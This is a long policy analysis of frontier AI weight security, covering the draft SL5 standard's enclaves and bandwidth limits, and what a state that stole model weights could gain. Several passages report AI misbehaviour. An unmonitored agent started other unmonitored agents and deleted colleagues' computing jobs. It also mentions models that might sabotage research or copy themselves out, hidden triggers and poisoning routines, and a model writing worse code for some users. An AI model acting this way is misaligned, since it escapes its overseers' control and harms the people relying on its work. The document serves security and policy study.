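Thiergart and colleagues have written the most detailed public plan for reaching the top level, SL5. It is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from the leading developers. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It also goes further than RAND did by covering research secrets and sabotage as well as weights.

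Under the draft, model development would move to a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only code that had passed tests and carried an approved digital signature could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to remove the weights even if the other defences failed.

This limit works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A hypothetical enclave limited to one megabit per second could still send more than 100,000 characters of text a second, but would need about six months to send two terabytes of weights. The delay would help only if somebody noticed the theft in time, and RAND found that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others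 thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The buildings would resemble the rooms where governments read their most secret papers. They would have shielding to keep electronic signals in, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there together. At least one person with that clearance would also have to help approve any operation on the weights.

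Suppliers are harder to control because no AI developer makes everything it uses. The draft calls for companies to inspect and test their hardware and to buy from approved manufacturers. It also calls for chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully do this, since some of their protections depend on the computer's main processor and were not designed to resist physical attack. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so an AI developer that wants them in 2029 has to request them now.

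Data from outside would have to wait in a separate area until software, and in doubtful cases a person, had checked it for hidden attacks on the model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link between sites can be made safe from a state.

### The cost in speed

These rules would interfere with ordinary research. Engineers could not write and run code interactively in an enclave. Anyone training a model or studying its internal workings would have to wait for approval of each program. Larger transfers between sites would go by encrypted disk, which could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. To limit the disruption, the draft allows faster experiments with fewer restrictions on the wider isolated network, away from the weights.

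RAND's experts disagreed largely about these costs. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software for using a model without direct access to its weights could narrow the disagreement, because most researchers need only the model's output. World Journal reports that Rosen, now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warned that stronger protection would slow companies down and have a real economic cost. None of these sources measures the slowdown.

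As a hypothetical example, if strong security slowed the leader's research by 20 per cent while its rival continued at full speed, the leader would lose about 2.4 months of its lead each year. At that rate, a six-month lead, roughly Lohn's estimate of American models' lead over Chinese ones, would last two and a half years. If a successful theft would wipe out the whole six months, and the security reliably prevented it, the security would be worth the delay in the first year only if the chance of theft that year was above 40 per cent. This calculation leaves out any harm the thief might do with the model, which is the public's main reason for wanting it protected. A company that thinks only about its competitive position may therefore choose less security than its government would like.

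### Whether companies can do it alone

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that some of the measures, especially for SL5, need further research and development. Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 post that ASL-3 had proved feasible. According to a summary of the post on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, the company thought it might be unable to meet levels above ASL-3 alone, and cited RAND's conclusion.

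Thiergart and colleagues call their clearance system the strongest that a private company could feasibly run, but they leave open whether it would be enough without classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Rosen thinks developers need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

This is a fair amount of agreement, but it comes from a small circle of specialists, several of whom have worked for the government or the AI companies. RAND reported the range of its experts' views but not how many held each one, and they disagreed widely about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state.

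### Whether a file in daily use can be safe

History supports pessimism about defending against a state. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike a secret archive, a commercial AI company also has to keep its most valuable file, the model weights, in use all day. Encryption protects stored weights well, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. RAND judged that standard methods and products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

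Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would reduce this weakness. It keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, so an intruder elsewhere in the computer sees only scrambled numbers. In mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for regular use with AI models, and the gaps in Nvidia's newer chips suggest it still needs work.

The case for optimism is that weights, unlike research secrets, are too large to memorise, and hardly anyone needs to read them. The hardest models to protect are those that serve millions of customers over the internet, but Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that a company uses internally to automate its own AI research. These could run on an isolated network without cutting off any customers.

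SL5 therefore looks more achievable for a few internal models than for a company's whole business. An imperfect defence could still be useful. If frontier models are superseded every six months, delaying a thief by a year protects most of the weights' value.

### AI in attack and defence

Both sides can use AI, and it is unclear which gains more. Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and said that attackers could now work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. States already have resources, so weaker attackers may gain most. But RAND defines its security levels by what attackers can do, so if AI gives a criminal gang some of the abilities of an intelligence service, a company at SL3 will fall below that level unless it improves its security.

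The leading developers have one advantage in being able to use their best models before anyone else. They can search their own software for flaws while an attacker still has to work with a weaker model. Anthropic held back Mythos partly for this reason, and used the time to help others secure critical software. The advantage lasts only until rivals catch up, and flaws can remain unfixed in some places long after they are found. RAND mentions a breach at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, which began with a software flaw on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

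A company's own AI systems may also become a new kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues say that a misaligned or compromised model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, but their first draft has no defences specific to this. Anthropic has already had trouble keeping track of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Thezvi recounts a case from the August report in which an employee not covered by the company's AI monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started others, also unmonitored, and Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic said in August that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such computers.

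## What a stolen model gives the thief and what it does not

A foreign intelligence service that steals a complete copy of a developer's best model can use the model, train it further, use it to speed up AI research at home, and study how the developer built it. Some of these gains arrive within days and others take years, and most depend on how many chips the thief has.

### Immediate use

The thief can start using the model as soon as it has the model running on its own machines. It would probably first train away the model's refusals, which is a small job compared with the original training. It could then give the model secret material that it would never enter into an American company's service, such as intercepted messages or the designs of its own weapons.

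Nobody else could switch off the thief's copy, an advantage even the American government lacks with the models it uses. In August 2026, Defense One reported that parts of the NSA had temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the Trump administration over export controls. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

The same report suggests what an intelligence service wants from such a model. Anonymous current and former officials said that the NSA was using the technology to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A Chinese service with a stolen copy could use it against American networks. The officials described only an evaluation, which falls short of a successful attack.

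Cyber operations are the strongest case for immediate use of a stolen model because they need no factory or laboratory, and the thief already employs people who can use the results. Network defenders rely on layers so that no single defence has to hold. Lohn told the US commission on China that an AI attacker can defeat this strategy, even with ordinary tools, by probing continually and learning where the holes are. A capable model could also let a state attack more targets, because copies of it could make up for a shortage of skilled operators.

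A stolen model would lose some of this value as defenders used the original to find and fix software flaws. But fixes reach real systems slowly. Some machines cannot easily be restarted, and a faulty fix can crash them. Lohn reported that some software maintainers had stopped offering rewards for finding flaws because they received more reports than they could handle. Anthropic had not released its full list of flaws, for a similar reason. A thief with the same model could presumably find many of these flaws before they were fixed.

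A stolen model might give China's hackers only a limited advantage. According to Lohn, most major intrusions of the past came from lapses such as default passwords, and a weaker model can exploit those too. Chinese models are also only about half a year behind, so the theft would give the hackers capabilities they would otherwise get about six months later. That could be very valuable during a crisis but much less so in a quiet year.

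### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 American agencies published two statements about AI and encryption, both quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In the first, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. They added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In the second, the NSA urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, machines still in development that could break some current codes.

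The difference in tone is probably due to the audience. A military network carries information that must stay secret for decades, so its owners have to worry about attacks that nobody can carry out yet. The NSA did call the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", a phrase that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also quotes.

Neither statement identifies the companies or the affected systems. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that the government had not approved anyway, but does not say that anyone has broken them. It also suggests a larger version of RSA, one of the most common forms of encryption, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. The agency would be unlikely to recommend that if it thought RSA as a whole had failed. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as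 government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Gupta's report that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards goes further than either official statement.

Some of the confusion came from timing. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant codes, and said it had no practical consequences for today's systems. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but would not say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story.

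A discovery of this kind would be most useful to a thief against data it has already collected. The NSA said that adversaries are storing encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and better encryption will not protect messages they have already intercepted. New messages will also be exposed for some time. An order that President Trump signed in June gives agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

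However, a method of breaking a code may fit in a short document and is not necessarily in the weights. CBS News points out that such methods could also be stolen from the AI companies. A thief that took only the weights would have to make the discovery again. It would know that the discovery was possible and could set many copies of the model to work on it, but the official statements do not say how much the companies' researchers had to help the model. The agencies also expect these capabilities to spread to criminals and American adversaries in time, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). If they are right, theft would only make this happen sooner.

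### How many copies a thief could run

The number of copies a thief can run depends mainly on chip memory. For example, a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.13 terabytes. That is enough for the model but leaves little room for its working memory, which holds the text of every task in progress. Sixteen chips per copy would provide enough room, and 100,000 chips could then run 6,250 copies.

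A trillion weights is a realistic size. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, has up to that many, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It uses only about 37 billion of them in each step, but the rest must stay in memory in case the next step uses them.

One copy can also do many jobs at once. Sixteen chips have about 1.26 terabytes of memory free after loading the model. If a long task needed 10 gigabytes of working memory, again an illustrative figure, each copy could handle about 125 tasks at a time, and the 6,250 copies together could handle about 780,000. Each task would run more slowly than it would alone.

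Analysts estimate China's chip stock in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, and cautions that this measure alone is not enough. In the most recent estimate, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on one in the South China Morning Post. The total includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about one million H100-equivalents that Chinese users reach through foreign cloud services.

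Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a lower estimate, though for an earlier date. It puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, which implies that China had about two million in total. Epoch AI thinks the smuggled amount could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so these totals are rough.

On the American side, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's total at about five million, roughly a quarter of the world's. The table applies the sixteen-chip rule to all of these and treats each H100-equivalent as one H200. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

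| Chips | H100-equivalents | Copies of the illustrative model |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| All of China's compute, 2026 (ServerNews) | 4.6 million | 287,500 |
| The same without foreign cloud services | 3.6 million | 225,000 |
| A tenth of those 3.6 million | 360,000 | 22,500 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 million | 106,250 |
| Google (Epoch AI) | 5 million | 312,500 |

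The figures in the last column are upper limits. The H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a fleet of H100s would need about 28 chips per copy and could run little more than half as many copies. China would also be unwise to run a stolen model in a foreign cloud, where the owner of the machines might notice it or cut off access.

The fourth row seems the most relevant to a secret programme. With a tenth of the chips on its own soil, China could run 22,500 copies, far more than an intelligence service is likely to need for hacking or analysis. It might not have to take many chips from its companies. A second ChinaTalk analysis, which estimates China's compute from demand, assumes only 10 to 30 per cent of the country's installed chips are in use at any given moment. The analysis calls this figure contested, and some chips probably sit idle because they are hard to use.

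The compute limit is much more serious for a state that wants to give the model to its whole economy. American companies have far more chips than China. Google and four other US companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, or about 14 million H100-equivalents if Google's five million are a quarter of the world total. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in each of the two years to the end of 2025. If it did so again in 2026, OpenAI alone would finish the year with 6.8 million H100-equivalents, well above the estimate for all of China.

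Counting copies also understates the American advantage because newer chips run each copy faster. Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much work as an H200 when a model carries out long tasks, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for this kind of work but only 50 per cent of its peak computing power. Per unit of peak computing power, Blackwell chips could therefore do about 2.7 times as much of this work as other chips. If OpenAI had only Blackwells and China had none, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would do about as much as China's 4.6 million, though this assumption exaggerates the contrast.

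Those capacities are calculated, and in a test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran on a GB300 at only about half the calculated speed. But the direction of the difference is clear enough. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China chips roughly in the H200's class, while American developers install newer ones.

China cannot soon make up the difference with its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei, the country's main AI chip maker, would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its factories. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 1 to 2 per cent of all American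 production.

A thief that wanted to use Huawei's chips would also have to adapt the model to them. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before V4 came out so that the model would run well on their hardware. A thief would have to adapt a stolen model without the American developer's help. Only one Chinese-made processor, the Ascend 950PR, can use FP8, a common one-byte number format. On the others, the thief might have to store each weight in two bytes, which would double the memory needed for each copy of the model. At first, the thief could avoid these problems by using the Nvidia chips already in China.

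Stealing a model's weights would let China skip training, where its chip shortage is much worse than it is for running a secret copy. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a sixteenfold advantage in training compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) found from satellite images and public records that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has roughly 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Large training runs work best with very many chips close together, whereas a copy that needs sixteen chips can run in any ordinary data centre.

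### A base for further training

The thief can train the stolen model further on its own material, such as Chinese military documents or records of past cyber operations, and get a specialist model for a small fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. How well this works depends on the engineers, and China has many who already train large models.

A stolen model would also be unusually useful for distillation, which means training other models on its outputs. Ordinary distillation uses the text that a customer receives. Someone with the weights can also see the probability the model gave to every possible next word, and all the reasoning that the developer hides from customers, so each answer provides more information for training. The thief could use this to train smaller models that fit Chinese chips, or to improve the models its companies already sell, which would spread the benefit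 much further than copies of the stolen model could.

The disadvantage is that the model may contain hidden triggers, and Lohn gave two reasons why Chinese officials would take the danger seriously. Code that Anthropic leaked in March 2026 included a routine meant to poison models built to copy its product. And the security company CrowdStrike had found DeepSeek's model wrote code with more security flaws when told the work was for Tibetans or Uighurs. Whatever the cause, this shows that a model can do worse work for some users than for others without any warning. A state would have to test a stolen model for a long time before using it to write software for its army, and might still miss something.

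### Help with the thief's AI research

Banerjee imagined a model that makes AI research five times as fast, and assumed that a thief would get the same speedup as the developer. A thief with fewer chips would probably get a smaller speedup, because a model can speed up researchers' thinking and coding, but the time they spend waiting for experiments to finish depends on chips.

Suppose the model makes thinking and coding five times as fast but leaves waiting time unchanged. If the leader's researchers used to spend 40 per cent of their time waiting, their research becomes about 1.9 times as fast overall. If the thief's researchers used to spend 70 per cent of their time waiting, theirs becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. The research multiplier therefore depends on who is using the weights and with how much compute, as well as on the weights themselves.

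A stolen model might speed up the thief's own AI research. If it is good enough, it might design better experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them. It might also find ways to get more out of Chinese chips, which would help all of China's other AI work. Both gains would be largest if the model were well ahead of anything the thief has. A model only slightly better than the thief's own would add little, because Chinese researchers can already use Chinese models, and to some extent American ones, for the same tasks.

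The thief would also need the software that lets a model work as a researcher. Developers write programs that let their models run code, search files, start experiments and check results, and they train the models to use those particular programs. A competent team could build its own versions in far less time than it takes to train a frontier model, but the stolen model might do worse with them at first.

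### What the file reveals and what is missing

A thief can learn the model's architecture from the weights, and an expert could use it to estimate roughly how much compute the developer spent on training and how much the model costs to run. Rival developers might copy the design if it is cheaper to run than their own. But the weights do not show which other designs the developer tried and abandoned, or why.

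If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, a thief could learn more by asking it questions. Banerjee thinks the same might be true of a model that keeps learning while people use it, since it could pick up knowledge from the developer's researchers. One of his readers doubted that developers put their secrets in the training data, and thought a thief might be unable to extract them even if they did. A model seems more likely to have learned secrets in either way if the developer uses it only internally for research, and this is also the sort of model a state would most want to steal.

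Four important things do not come with the file:

- **The training code.** Developers write complex software to train one model on tens of thousands of chips and to recover when some of them fail. A Chinese developer has its own code, but would have to adapt it to the stolen model.
- **The data.** A model memorises fragments of what it reads, and nobody can recover the full collection from the weights. The thief could have the model write new training material, which would replace only part of it.
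- **The people.** The developer's researchers know which problems came up in training and how they solved them. China can try to hire such people, and Lohn said that it has used both generous offers and coercion to bring researchers to the country.
- **The next model.** The thief's copy stays as good as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it.

Banerjee remarks that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets as well. That is plausible if the developer's code, documents and weights are all on connected networks, but less so if the weights are kept isolated. An insider who could copy the weights might have no access to the training data.

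The know-how that a stolen model file lacks may also become easier to steal. Know-how like that of Lohn's lithography engineers used to be mostly in people's heads. He pointed out that companies are now writing it down for AI systems to use, and a hacker can steal what they write. This probably applies to AI developers too, since they use their own models more than almost anyone.

### What earlier espionage achieved

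A study of older technologies suggests that theft helps a follower less than the victim tends to fear. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) examines why China had not matched American weapons despite its spying, by comparing two attempts to catch up with a leader. In the naval race of 1890 to 1915, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's within a few years. A century later, China used extensive cyber-espionage to try to match American stealth fighters such as the F-22. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior, partly because China could not build a good enough engine.

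Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to growing complexity. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another, and engineers learn to make them work together through years of trial and error. Design drawings contain very little of that experience. The copier also needs suppliers, laboratories and test sites that few countries have. With only two cases, Gilli and Gilli cannot say how much the spying helped, and China might have been further behind without it. Their evidence better supports the conclusion that stolen designs were not enough.

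Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured how much East Germany benefited from industrial espionage. They matched records of all the information that East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989 to individual industries. They then compared this with the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed in industries that received more stolen information. They estimate that without espionage the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

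East Germany benefited from twenty years of spying on a neighbour that shared its language, but remained far behind. Intelligence services do not choose their targets at random, so some of the measured effect may have other causes. The result did hold up when the researchers allowed for other ways technology could have reached the East.

Two other findings make the comparison with AI more worrying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information, and the weights of a frontier model would be an exceptionally valuable piece. Espionage also helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level, and China's AI developers are similarly close to the leaders.

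A stolen model differs from a stolen weapon design because it does not have to be manufactured. The difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe arise when a country has to build what it has copied. China would have to build an F-22 from stolen drawings before it could fly one, but a stolen model needs only chips to run on, and China could run it the same week.

Their argument still applies to the chips, though. Like the makers of the J-20's engine, Huawei and its suppliers have to master a complex production process that other companies took decades to develop. Many of the chips that China's leading foundry makes are faulty. The argument also applies to some extent to building the next model, where experience and failed attempts matter a great deal. But China is better placed to build models than it was to build jet engines, because its developers' models are already only months behind the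 best.

East Germany could pass stolen information to its factories without revealing its source to them or to the West. A state that gave a stolen model to millions of people to raise productivity across its economy would find it harder to hide the model's origin, because the developer would probably recognise the model.

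## What theft does to the leader's advantage

A theft could remove most of the American lead in AI for a while. China would have to make faster progress than the company it stole from, with fewer chips, to remove the lead entirely. The stolen copy would probably hurt the company less than cheaper models trained on it and the company's own response to the theft.

### How far ahead the United States is

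The lead that matters here is the time China would need to reach the capability of today's best American model. Nobody can observe that in advance, so most published figures are backward-looking. Researchers take the best Chinese model, find the earlier American model that it matches, and count the months between the two releases. That count equals the time China would need only while both countries move at the same speed.

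On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by less, an average of four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI. This figure compares models by how they are released, not by country, though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to get from one to the other, so points convert only roughly into months.

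*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber skills alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models 70 narrow tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as American models released four months earlier. On the networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer networks than tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. The lag was longer for most of 2025, at 6 to 10 months, but AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the recent jump made by Anthropic's Mythos. An October 2026 result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber.

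The measured gap between American and Chinese models can change by half a year depending on the tests used. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind.

A lead of a few months can be a large difference in ability. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each test task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It estimates the values that best fit all the results, which puts every model on one scale, and then compares the Chinese model, V4, with the trend of American models over time. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve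 times V4's.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It cautions that testers may run the open models on outside companies' servers that make them perform worse.

Single releases can also distort the picture. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01 wrote in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the benchmark results, taken at face value, seemed to support that headline, but did not think they settled the question. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which explains part of the difference. Tom's Hardware's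 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder.

All these figures leave out models that outsiders cannot test. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months, a personal estimate, to a measured lead of six to seven months. China may have private models too, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that some of them could be very good.

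According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in June that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026. That would be about eight months after Anthropic first gave selected customers access. A reasonable estimate of the lead is seven months for released models and nine months if unreleased ones are included.

### Whether one theft would erase the lead

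Mahmood told the House select committee on China that Beijing "can erase this lead" by stealing American intellectual property (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). He meant both trade secrets and weights, but thought weights were in some respects the more acute weakness because a thief can use the full model immediately. Khanna's warning about a single click depends on the same idea.

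Theft would erase the leader's advantage only if the thief got the leader's best model, ran it well without delay, and then kept up with a company that has more chips and is already working on the next model. A simple calculation shows how much each condition matters.

Suppose the follower trails the leader by *L* months. It steals a model that is *a* months behind the leader's best and needs *d* months to run it well. The leader advances by *d* months in that time, so the gap becomes *a* + *d*. With *L* = 7, *a* = 1 and *d* = 1, the gap falls from seven months to two.

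How the gap changes after the theft depends on the follower's pace relative to the leader's. If the follower moves at 60 per cent of the leader's pace, it falls a further 0.4 months behind every month, so the gap grows from two months back to seven after 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 months. If the two move at equal pace, the gap stays at two months. The table shows results under other assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

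| Case | L | *a* | *d* | Gap after the theft | Months gained | Months until the gap is back at L, at 60% of the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12.5 |
| The same, but slow to set up | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Newest internal model, with unreleased models counted in the lead | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Latest released model, same lead | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
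| Six-month-old checkpoint, same lead | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2.5 |

How much the thief gains depends heavily on Mahmood's first condition, that the thief gets the best model. Stealing the newest internal model gains the thief eight months, while stealing a checkpoint from half a year ago gains almost nothing. His second condition, that the thief can use the model immediately, is nearly true for a state that has its chips and engineers ready.

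The gap does not fall to zero in any of these cases, and it can do so only if the follower is faster than the leader after the theft. At 120 per cent of the leader's pace, the thief in the main example would draw level 11 months after the theft. Without the theft, a follower that fast would have caught up in 35 months, so the theft would have brought the date forward by two years.

The assumption that China would slow to 60 per cent of the leader's pace after a theft is consistent with the fairly steady distance it has kept until now, because following is easier than leading. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data for a fraction of what it cost a few months earlier. Mahmood also thinks independent work would be very unlikely to produce such a regular lag.

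The Institute for Progress estimated that American developers' advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead, but that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the effect of distillation as similar to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the American lead depends on tighter controls on chips and distillation.

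A thief only two months behind the leader would have much less to copy than a follower seven months behind, so its pace would probably drop at first and recover as the gap widened. If its pace rose steadily from 60 per cent of the leader's at a gap of two months to 100 per cent at seven, the gap after *t* months would be 7 − 5e^(−0.08*t*) months. Half of the thief's gain would be gone after nearly nine months. The gap would be about 5.2 months after 12.5 months, so the benefit would fade more slowly than in the simple calculation.

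Even if the gap returns to its old size, the theft may still have helped the thief. If a shortage of chips would have slowed China to 60 per cent in any case, then without the theft the gap would have grown from seven months to more than 12 over the same period. The theft would still have left China about five months better off.

Curbing distillation would make theft more valuable. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If China fell 13 months behind, the lag its compute implies, the theft in the main example would gain it 11 months instead of five.

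A state that could steal every new model would never fall far behind. If it stole one every six months and progressed at 60 per cent of the leader's pace in between, the gap in the main example would stay below four and a half months. Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would then tighten its security, but he would not be surprised if it got many.

Mahmood also repeats Gladstone AI's claim that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that theft can erase the lead, because Chinese models have remained months behind throughout. The thefts may not have happened, or they may have done little to improve the models that China releases. A state may also be using stolen models in secret, which no public test would reveal.

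### When the stolen model speeds up research

Theft would affect the leader's advantage differently if models speed up AI research. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China could reach lasting parity by stealing internal models built to automate research. The stolen model would speed up the thief's research too, but the leader would have more chips to use with it and would soon replace it with a better model.

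Suppose the leader has just begun to use a model that makes its research 1.9 times as fast. A rival seven months behind steals the model the same day and has it running a month later. Because the rival has fewer chips for experiments, the model makes its research only 1.3 times as fast. After six months, the leader moves to a new model that makes its research 3 times as fast. The table counts progress in months of research at the unaided speed, starting from the leader's position on the day of the theft.

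| Months after the theft | Leader | Thief | The same rival if it had not stolen the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 6.5 | −1 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 14.3 | 5 |

After a year, the thief is 15.1 months of unaided research behind the leader, more than twice the original gap, even though the theft went perfectly. The gap is still growing, but without the theft it would be 24.4 months.

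A backward-looking measure would put the thief only about five months behind, because the leader covered those 15 months of progress in five. But at its own speed, the thief would need more than 11 months to reach the leader's present position. When research speeds differ this much, the usual published figures would make the thief look much closer than it is.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that an improvement doesn't narrow the relative gap in compute between two sides if it benefits both equally. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and an improvement that benefited all three equally would leave that ratio unchanged. Copying therefore helps a developer with little compute catch up only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leader.

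Theft narrows the leader's advantage at first, since the thief gets a better model and the leader gets nothing. Afterwards both do research with the same model, and the side with more chips can run more copies of it and test more of the ideas they produce. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same, although in April 2026 it thought such gains were noticeable at most. It also notes that a developer which instantly learned a rival's methods would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. A thief avoids that wait for the stolen model but would still face it when training the next one.

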